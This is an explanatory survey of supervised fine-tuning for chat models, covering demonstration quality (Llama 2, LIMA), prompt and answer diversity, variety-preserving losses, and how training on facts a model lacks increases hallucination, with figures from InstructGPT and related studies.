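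Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta chose demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. They started with public instruction data, but found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples and paid vendors to produce better ones, stopping after 27,540. They report that this notably improved the results.

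This development decision does not isolate the effect of quality, because the new examples also suited dialogue better and came from different writers. The team also observed that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, which is more direct evidence of the writers' influence.

Meta screened its annotators more broadly than OpenAI had. Candidates took four tests, including timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the last test they answered at least 6 of 18 prompts, and the team graded every response. Once annotators were at work, content managers reviewed their answers and could approve them, fix small faults, or reject them and explain what was wrong.

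Even so, Touvron and colleagues found that proficient annotators varied widely in their writing, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learned this variation, including the poorly written tail, as the 70/30 calculation predicts. They observed this in their work but report no controlled test of it.

Meta also compared 180 of the human answers with answers sampled from the SFT model and was surprised that the model's were often competitive. This is consistent with the model having learned from the worst of the human answers as well as the rest. A model that exactly reproduced its annotators' distribution of answers would write as well as an annotator picked at random, usually well and sometimes badly. Meta concluded that it could move more of its annotation effort to comparisons, where people judge answers they might not have been able to write.

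### A thousand curated examples

Zhou and colleagues used far less data. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing set of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves.

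The selection aimed for consistency as well as quality. Zhou and colleagues took only top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They wrote their own examples in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In terms of the 70/30 example, they removed the careless answers and narrowed the range of the careful ones, which left the model less variety to imitate.

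Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard, and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57 percent of cases. LIMA did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written examples.

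The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of the answers excellent and judged that 12 percent failed to meet the prompt's requirements. They acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Most of the test prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors, who had been in contact with the group that wrote training examples, so the test may have favored LIMA somewhat.

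Comparisons between whole models cannot show which feature of the data mattered, so Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained it on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering raised the average grade by about half a point. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no clear difference. The filters selected for length and style as well as quality, so some of the improvement may have come from ChatGPT giving higher grades to certain formats.

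### What the evaluation measures

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, tested how far LIMA's result depends on the evaluation method. They trained MosaicML's open base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on instruction sets of nearly 60,000. The larger sets had shorter answers and more of the tasks found in standard benchmarks.

When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, it preferred the 30-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's data to the one trained on 56,200 examples in 60.7 percent of cases. But on a suite of 34 benchmarks covering skills such as factual knowledge and reading comprehension, training on LIMA's data raised the base models' scores less than training on the larger sets did.

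The larger sets had this advantage because their examples resembled the test, not because of their size. When Jha and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 56,200, it did as well on the benchmarks as with the full set. The smaller model needed 5,000 examples to match its full-set results. Since the samples were random, careful selection cannot explain why so few examples were enough.

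Training on LIMA's examples combined with one of these small samples gave benchmark results close to those from the full sets. GPT-4 also preferred the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combination to the one trained on LIMA alone in 65.1 percent of cases. For the larger model, the figure was 46.7 percent, so the added examples did it little harm.

Jha and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor long, confident answers and bullet points, and LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullets. The researchers did not check how much length influenced GPT-4's verdicts, or repeat the training runs to see how much results varied by chance. LIMA's success with human judges is harder to dismiss, but people comparing two answers may also reward presentation. Neither GPT-4's verdicts nor human preferences are a good test of whether a model has learned to be accurate.

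### How much data, and how clean

Lambert notes that large model-written datasets now work best on most tasks, so a thousand examples is no longer a good guide to how much data to use. The 2023 experiments mostly tested whether a model would answer in a suitable format and use knowledge it already had, which a small dataset can teach. They are weaker evidence about behavior that the examples leave out. LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test dialogues. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

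The case for removing wrong answers has held up better. The 2026 experiments on label errors support it under controlled conditions, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and narrow tasks. They also show that a clear majority of correct answers can offset many wrong ones when there is a single right answer. Careful labelers respond to open-ended requests in many different ways, so their answers agree less and are less able to outweigh careless answers. This gives the developer more reason to remove careless answers before training.

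## Too little variety in prompts and answers

Even careful demonstrations can be too similar. If the prompts resemble each other, the model may follow familiar requests well and misread others. Developers therefore pay attention to prompt diversity, which is how much the training requests vary in task, wording and format. SFT can also reduce output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, because the training set usually contains only one answer per prompt.

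### Labelers' prompts and customers' requests

Customers wrote only 1,430 (11 percent) of the prompts in InstructGPT's SFT training data, and labelers wrote the rest. Reusing one instruction with different worked examples inflated the number of labeler prompts. For example, if a labeler writes one instruction and six worked examples, a program can make 20 prompts with that same instruction by choosing a different set of three examples each time.

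The later training stages used more customer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts from both sources for the reward model and 31,000 prompts, all from customers, for PPO. To keep a few customers from dominating, they took at most 200 prompts from each and removed prompts that shared a long opening. InstructGPT was therefore trained on over twenty times as many customer prompts as the SFT model. Some of its lead over the SFT model on customers' prompts may come from this additional training data rather than from the comparisons.

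A model can sometimes follow kinds of instructions that are rare in its fine-tuning data. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, yet the model wrote a story about a frog when asked in French. However, it followed instructions in other languages only some of the time.

OpenAI also tested whether public datasets could replace these prompts. It fine-tuned one copy of its largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, each set nearly 80 times the size of OpenAI's own. Labelers then compared both models' answers to customers' prompts with the SFT model's answers. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which labelers prefer its answer, so two equally good models would each score 50 percent. The FLAN model's win rate was 29.8 percent and the T0 model's was 26.8 percent. InstructGPT's was 73.4 percent against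 the same SFT model.

The FLAN and T0 models clearly lost to the SFT model, with win rates below 30 percent, although the paper describes them as slightly worse. When labelers rated answers on a seven-point scale, these models did about as well as the original GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt in front of each request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for that prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Public datasets contain easily graded tasks, whereas customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. It is also hard for public datasets to match the variety of real users' inputs. The test cannot separate these reasons or rule out others, such as the public answers often being just a label or a phrase, or the judges coming from the team that wrote the SFT demonstrations. Still, training on a million examples with the wrong mix of requests gave worse results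 than training on 13,000 with a better mix.

### More instructions or more examples

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, varied the number of instructions while keeping the number of training examples fixed at a million. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given the rule "an → or" and the input "banana", for instance, the model should replace the first match and write "borana". They trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch.

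Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw each rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. In a second version of the experiment, the model had to copy the input unchanged if the rule did not apply. Models trained on only a few rules copied every input, even when the rule applied.

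Training on many rules was not enough if they were all of one type. The researchers restricted some training sets to strings with a regular structure, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated pattern (abcabc) or a mirrored one. Models trained on a single structure handled new rules with that structure but scored zero on less regular strings. Models trained on all three structures could also handle less regular strings if they saw enough rules.

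Real requests also include a few very common tasks and many rare ones. When the researchers gave some rules far more examples than others, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse, because many rules hardly appeared in the training data. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules got only slightly worse. A developer may not need to balance a dataset that covers enough different tasks.

The threshold of 400 is specific to this task and these small models, and doesn't indicate how many instructions a chatbot needs. The general pattern also held for Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, on a harder task that combined replacing a word with encrypting it. When trained on few instructions, the model solved only the cases with nothing to replace.

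Later the same year, Zhang, Wang and Charton moved on to real instruction data in *ONLY-IF* (2024). They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a base model for programming, on coding tasks and replaced some of those tasks with general requests from Alpaca. The scores below are averages over four coding tests.

| Training examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 20,000 coding | 64.2 |
| 18,000 coding and 2,000 general | 67.1 |
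| 15,000 coding and 5,000 general | 64.5 |
| 75,000 coding | 66.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding tasks with general requests improved the model's coding more than adding 55,000 coding tasks did, but only by 0.7 points. Most of the gain from general requests disappeared when they made up a quarter of the data.

Broadening the training data raised scores much more on tests of instruction following than on other tests. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a general base model, on 20,000 math, coding and logic problems, and it scored 25.3 on instruction following. Using 80,000 such problems did not help, and the model scored 24.7. When they replaced half of the original 20,000 problems with requests from OpenOrca, a broader dataset, the score rose to 43.9, while the average on the other tests rose only from 47.3 to 49.0.

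The researchers credit diversity, but OpenOrca's requests may also have been closer to those in the instruction-following test. Resemblance to the test also explained the benchmark results of Jha and colleagues. The two explanations often lead to the same advice, because a developer who does not know what users will ask can prepare only by covering many kinds of request.

### Variety at the expense of quality

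Someone who selects demonstrations from a large pool has to decide how much quality to give up for variety. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, made this choice explicit with a method called QDIT. It measures the diversity of a selected set *A* by how well it represents the whole pool *V*:

$$
d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)
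$$

To measure the diversity of a selection, QDIT takes each request in the pool, finds the most similar request in the selection, and adds up these similarities. Suppose the pool contains 90 requests for recipes and 10 for legal advice, with a similarity of 1 within a topic and 0 between topics. The first recipe request selected adds 90 to the total. A second recipe request adds nothing, but the first legal request adds 10. QDIT selects one demonstration at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases a weighted sum of diversity and quality. The quality scores come from ChatGPT or from a reward model.

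Selecting for quality alone made the set less diverse than a random sample, because the highest-scoring demonstrations tended to be alike. Bukharin and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on selections from five datasets. Choosing by quality raised the average reward-model score of the model's answers by 11.6 percent over random selection. Also selecting for diversity raised the average by only another 1.5 percent, but it raised the average for the worst tenth of answers by 5.2 percent, so the model trained on a more varied set was less likely to fail badly on an unfamiliar request.

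These figures probably overstate the importance of quality. A reward model supplied the quality scores for four of the five datasets, and the evaluation also used reward-model scores, so selection and grading favored similar answers. When another language model, Claude 2, compared answers directly, diversity mattered more. Models trained on QDIT's selections did 4.17 percent better on average than those trained on selections by quality alone. On the Alpaca data, selecting by quality alone did slightly worse than picking at random.

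Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, measured variety by what users want. They had ChatGPT label each request with short tags for its intentions, such as "information retrieval", and merged near-duplicates, which left about 6,600 tags. They defined a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags that appear in it, and its complexity as the average number of tags per request. From a pool of 306,044 demonstrations, they chose 6,000 that covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on this selection scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Vicuna, trained from the same base model on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39.

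That selection was both varied and complex, so the researchers also changed one property at a time. With 6,000 examples and an average of five tags per request, scores rose as the set covered more tags, but hardly changed between 50 and 90 percent coverage. A random sample from the pool already covered 71.9 percent, so selecting for variety adds little when the pool is already broad. Complexity seems to have contributed more, since all ten selections with full coverage and more complex requests beat the random sample. InstructGPT's SFT prompts came from a much smaller group of writers, so selecting for variety may have helped more there.

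### Instructions that never change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found, according to Lin and colleagues, that SFT models did well on tasks like those in training but often failed when the instructions or the visual input changed. Models that went through reinforcement learning after SFT performed better under these changes.

Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was the card game in which a model learned to count every face card as 10, whatever the prompt said. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts used new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 percent of the puzzles with the usual names and none with new ones.

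A score of zero could mean that the model could no longer solve the puzzle or that it was still using the old names. To find out which, the researchers built a "fake environment" in which the prompt specifies numbers but the scoring program accepts only the original words. Qwen solved 93 percent of the puzzles there, so it could still solve them but was ignoring the new names. The researchers argue that it had learned to treat the instructions as irrelevant because they were the same in every training example.

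They then varied the instructions during training. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and defined them in the prompt, and the card game gave the face cards several values. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Ranges cover the results for three sets of new move names in Sokoban, or for two new face-card values in the card game. "Llama" refers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

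| Task and model | Training | Usual instructions | New instructions | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | SFT, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| | SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 0 |
| Sokoban, Llama | SFT, fixed prompt | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| | SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 85–91 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 43 | 10–28 | 0 |
| Card game, Qwen | SFT, fixed prompt | 61 | 23–25 | 1 |
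| | SFT, varied prompts | 78 | 70–71 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80–87 | 5 |
| Card game, Llama | SFT, fixed prompt | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| | SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64–72 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 92 | 83–87 | 0 |

Training on varied prompts largely fixed the failure, without any change to the loss function. The models now used the names and values in the prompt, so their scores in the fake environment fell to zero. Qwen had only partly shown the failure in the card game, where it sometimes followed the new values even after training on a fixed prompt.

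Varying the prompts did not make the models better at harder puzzles. On a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19 to 9 percent. The rate reached 40 percent when the demonstrations also included the reasoning before each answer. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on every test but one. The exception was a five-card version of the card game, where Llama did better after reinforcement learning.

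The researchers first trained a model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then used only its correct solutions as the demonstrations with reasoning. SFT passed on what that model had learned, but producing the demonstrations still required reinforcement learning. The researchers also reported the version of each model that did best on average across the tests, which inflates the results for all the methods.

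Both tasks are narrow decision problems with either a short list of legal moves or a single target number. It was obvious which part of the prompt needed to vary, and a program could generate the alternatives. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks and two models, and that results may differ for open-ended writing. For a chatbot, nobody knows in advance which constant features of the training prompts the model has learned to ignore. FLAN's ten templates per dataset offered some protection because the same task appeared in different words.

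### One written answer for each prompt

In expectation, the SFT loss favors a model that covers every answer labelers would write, as the forward KL divergence shows. But the training set contains only a sample of those answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a cat's name and 30 percent of labelers would write "Milo". If hundreds of labelers answered the prompt, the loss would be lowest when the model gave "Milo" a probability of about 0.3. If the only demonstration is "Milo", the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1.

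Other prompts can correct this. If the set also contains requests to name a kitten and a tomcat, with different answers, the model can learn that such requests have many good answers. A small set has few such similar prompts, and a model that is trained on it many times, as InstructGPT's SFT model was, can memorize each prompt and its answer separately.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suggest that variety is lost because the model fits the common patterns in the demonstrations and neglects rare ones, and because it forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. Not all narrowing is a fault, though, because a base model's answers to one prompt differ partly because some of them don't answer it. For example, GPT-3 responded to a request for a story with more requests.

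To measure the effect, they fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca and sampled several answers to each test prompt. Their main measure was Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores mean more variety. SFT raised the scores of all six models on a set of short instructions and of five models on a set of story openings. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, which had already gone through post-training and kept trying to reason before writing.

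### Losses that keep more variety

Klypa and Cherednichenko also compared the ordinary loss with several alternatives, including focal loss, which comes from computer vision. Focal loss multiplies the loss on a token by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. With γ = 2, a token at probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one at 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. This shifts the emphasis of training from tokens the model already predicts well to rare ones.

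Another alternative, GEM, stops pushing up the demonstrated token's probability sooner once the model favors that token. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that training with GEM is equivalent to computing the ordinary loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. For example, if the model gives the demonstrated token 0.8 and a synonym 0.2, squaring and rescaling turns these into 0.94 and 0.06. The upward push is proportional to the gap between the demonstrated token's probability and 1. Sharpening shrinks that gap from 0.20 to 0.06, so the push is weaker and the synonym keeps more of its probability.

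If training fully minimized the loss, GEM would give the same model as ordinary SFT sampled at a higher temperature. The researchers argue that real fine-tuning runs are too short and noisy to reach that minimum, so the two methods differ in practice. Their own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal weights. The table shows results for Mistral-12B on the short instructions, with quality scored by another language model.

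| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

λ-PR (last row), an earlier loss meant to balance quality and variety, produced by far the most varied answers as measured by Self-BLEU, but they were much worse than the base model's. Unrelated or incoherent answers can score as varied because they have few words in common, and so can answers that express the same idea in different words. However, the other losses ranked in largely the same order on NoveltyBench, which uses a trained classifier to count answers that differ in meaning, so the added variety was more than rephrasing.

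When a problem has one correct answer, training for variety can make each attempt less likely to be right. On a set of school math problems, TOFU raised the share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in several attempts from 81.7 to 88.0 percent, but it lowered the average attempt's success rate from 60.1 to 46.8 percent. A user who asks once is better off with the ordinary loss, while someone who can check many attempts might prefer TOFU.

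### Material for later reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples many answers from the model and raises the probability of the better ones, so it cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces. InstructGPT's comparisons also depended on variety. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, mostly from SFT models, and would have had little basis for ranking near-identical answers.

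Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, argue that a loss should encourage variety only where there is a real choice of next token. For example, a solution for the area of a rectangle can open in different ways, but only 15 can follow "5 × 3 =". Their method checks whether the two or three most probable tokens at each position together have nearly all the probability. If they do, it uses the ordinary loss. Otherwise it adds a small penalty, (*p* − ½)², which discourages the model from becoming certain of the demonstrated token.

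Researchers fine-tuned two models with each of several losses, applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them, and averaged the results on eight math benchmarks. DFT is a loss that weights each token by the model's confidence in it.

| Loss used in SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT (%) | After RL (%) | Llama-3.2-3B after SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.33 | 56.00 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
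| GEM | 40.89 | 55.46 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| DFT | 54.24 | 55.36 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

DFT produced by far the best model after SFT, but not the best one to continue training with reinforcement learning. Its answers were the least varied, and it gained the least from that training. More variety did not guarantee a better result, since GEM's answers were more varied than those from the ordinary loss but its models ended up worse.

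SED-SFT's final gains over the ordinary loss, 1.20 and 2.06 points, are small and depend on its settings. The larger gain came from exempting 70 percent of positions from the penalty. Exempting 50 or 80 percent gave an improvement of less than 0.1 points, and exempting only 20 percent gave a worse result than the ordinary loss.

Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and choose more varied answers. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, started from a pool of correct solutions to puzzles and selected two sets of equal size, one with solutions that took very different steps and one with solutions that resembled each other. They trained OLMo3-7B, an open model, on each set and then applied the same reinforcement learning. On puzzle types absent from the SFT data, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 16.9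 percentage points higher for the model trained on varied solutions. Over the whole test, that model solved 1,133 problems that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

This comparison exaggerates what a developer would gain, because nobody would normally choose the most similar solutions. The figures also come from single training runs. But varied selection had better average results than random selection on three public datasets. Even when one model wrote all the solutions, varied selection gained 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten math benchmarks.

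Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by how their reinforcement learning method uses its samples. It makes *G* attempts at each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. For a prompt that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

$$
P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G
$$

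Two models with the same average accuracy after SFT can produce very different shares of mixed groups. Suppose both average 50 percent and make eight attempts per prompt. If one always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, none of its groups are mixed and it learns nothing. If the other solves each prompt half of the time, over 99 percent of its groups are mixed.

The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of the 64 test prompts (54.7 percent), compared with 30 (46.9 percent) for the other model.

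The explanation also fits puzzles and math better than general requests. A checker for a math problem marks each answer only right or wrong, so ties are common. InstructGPT's reward model gives each answer a graded score, and two bad answers will seldom get the same score. The model can then learn through reinforcement learning even from a group of poor answers, as long as the answers differ.

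## Demonstrations that go beyond what the model knows

Even varied, careful, correct demonstrations can cause trouble if the labelers and the model know different things. Suppose a labeler looks up when an obscure architect was born and writes "She was born in 1931." If the base model never learned that fact in pretraining, SFT trains it to state a birth year without any basis. Conversely, if a labeler writes "I'm not sure" in reply to a question the model could have answered, SFT trains the model to withhold what it knows.

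John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, a demonstration with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output a fact it has. But if the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a demonstration with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't have the fact. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which facts the model has.

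### Why imitation leads to confident guesses

Goldberg considers Schulman's argument the strongest reason for using reinforcement learning. He limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, such as what commonly causes flu. When a demonstration contains an answer the model doesn't know, the model may memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Developers want the model to generalize, but when it generalizes from such demonstrations, it learns to give plausible answers without the knowledge to support them.

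The same conclusion follows from the loss. Let *h* be something the labeler knew that the prompt does not reveal, such as the architect's birth year. The model that best fits the labelers' answers gives answer *y* the probability

$$
p(y \mid x) = \sum_h q(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid x)
$$

where *q* describes how a labeler who knows *h* would answer, and *p*(*h* | *x*) is the model's own estimate of what *h* is. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then writing as if one had looked it up.

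Suppose the model can narrow the birth year down to ten equally likely years, and labelers always state the year outright. The best-fitting model gives each year a probability of 10 percent and gives "I'm not sure" a probability of zero, because no labeler wrote that. Its answer is wrong nine times out of ten but always sounds certain. The model's probabilities are accurate, but the user sees only the answer. The same problem arises with tool use. Labelers who are good at mental arithmetic seldom use a calculator, so a model that imitates them will seldom use one either, even if it needs one more often.

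Several readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may also teach the model the missing fact. Training on the Han Solo example raises the probability of "Solo", as the developer wanted, and pretraining teaches facts in much the same way. Goldberg's argument therefore depends on what SFT does in practice with facts that are new to the model.

### Training on facts the model lacks

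*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. In this literature, to hallucinate is to state something false or unsupported as if it were fact. The researchers used short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and first measured which answers the base model already knew. They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples, and recorded its most probable answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt, giving 170 answers per question.

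| Category | When the base model gave the correct answer | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | As its most probable answer, with all ten prompts | 24 |
| Maybe known | As its most probable answer, with some prompts | 23 |
| Weakly known | Only in sampled answers | 17 |
| Unknown | Never | 36 |

One question classed as unknown was where Benedict is located. The correct answer was Hubbard County, but the model's guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico. The model seems to lack the facts in this category, since models fine-tuned on other questions correctly answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions.

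The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0 percent, then fell to 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. The peak typically came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made little difference up to that point, but they lowered accuracy later, as the model learned them.

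To measure this damage, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line to the results from all their training runs:

$$
\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U
$$

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If the model learns additional unknown examples equal to a tenth of the set, predicted accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. The linear fit accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy.

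Training on a single category shows where accuracy drops. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent at the best point in training, then after 50 epochs.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

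After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, though the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. Training worked best on facts the model recalled only some of the time. It improved answers to other questions of that kind much more than training on highly known facts did.

This harm differs slightly from the one Schulman described. He warned that a model would answer questions when it did not know the answer, whereas this model started giving wrong answers to questions it had been able to answer. Every model in the comparison always gave an answer, so the experiment could not detect whether any had become less willing to admit ignorance. Some of the decline in accuracy may be ordinary forgetting.

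Gekhman and colleagues favor the explanation that the model learned a habit of ungrounded answering, because the harm spread to kinds of questions absent from training. For example, learning previously unknown answers to "Where is this place located?" lowered accuracy on "Who founded this company?". But forgetting could spread the same way. Sun and colleagues reported another possible mechanism in 2025. After a model learned new facts, the names in the answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned "Hubbard County" might then give it as the location of somewhere else. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which cites this finding, also objects that earlier experiments mostly mixed different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm.

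The main experiment used one model and short questions, but Gekhman and colleagues point to other work with similar findings. Lin and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning a model on answers from a pretrained model with fine-tuning it on answers from a version that could retrieve documents. The answers written with documents made the model less factual, probably because they contained facts it lacked. Meta applied this research to Llama 3 by choosing fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

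InstructGPT's SFT baseline trained for 16 epochs, more than the model in this experiment needed to reach its best accuracy. The comparison is rough because many of InstructGPT's demonstrations were stories, rewrites or summaries that required no obscure facts.

### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model has trouble fitting the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still lower its loss by learning what such answers look like in general. They call this a "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a test question is unfamiliar.

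They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set made predictions that approached an even split over the four letters. The model trained on the second set approached an even split between B and C, even on questions whose correct answer was A or D.

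The researchers then used trivia questions and measured unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. They made three training sets:

| Labels in the training set | What the model did as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | Gave more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Wrote "I don't know" more often |
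| As many "I don't know" labels, but not reserved for unfamiliar questions | Wrote "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

The first row shows the behavior Schulman predicted. The other two show that expressions of uncertainty have to appear where the model lacks knowledge, or it learns to use them regardless of what it knows.

For short factual questions, a developer can test what the model knows and write the labels to match, and the same SFT loss then teaches the model when to abstain. This weakens Goldberg's argument that developers must use reinforcement learning because they do not know what a model knows and so cannot write the right demonstrations. It also weakens Schulman's similar claim that SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when. Both claims are still reasonable for labelers who never test the model.

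### Made-up facts in InstructGPT

A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT's results seemed to contradict its argument. Labelers had checked how often each model made up information, and the SFT models did so less often than either the base models or the models trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement gives rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent for SFT and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report 41 percent for GPT-3 and 21 percent for InstructGPT.

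The chart in the paper combines models of different sizes. Another reader replied that, in the appendix's breakdown by size, SFT did better than InstructGPT only at 175 billion parameters. That reader added that the gap was smaller than InstructGPT's lead on measures such as following explicit constraints. Even if this is right, SFT's advantage matters because OpenAI's largest model, which it used in its main comparisons, has 175 billion parameters.

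However, these figures come from closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt contains the facts. A model that invents a detail in a summary has failed to keep to the text, regardless of what it learned in pretraining. Goldberg exempts such tasks from his argument and considers supervised training very effective for them, so he would expect SFT's low rate.

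A sample in the InstructGPT paper suggests one reason why reinforcement learning might do worse here. The prompt gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini, with a quantity only for the cheese, and asked for a shopping list. The labeler's demonstration just listed the ingredients. InstructGPT added amounts that were not in the recipe, including eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. Short, plain answers like the labeler's leave less room for invention, which may help a model that imitates them.

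TruthfulQA is closer to the disputed case. It contains 817 short questions, many of which invite a common misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, prompted with a few sample questions and answers.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 |
| InstructGPT | 71.2 | 68.9 |

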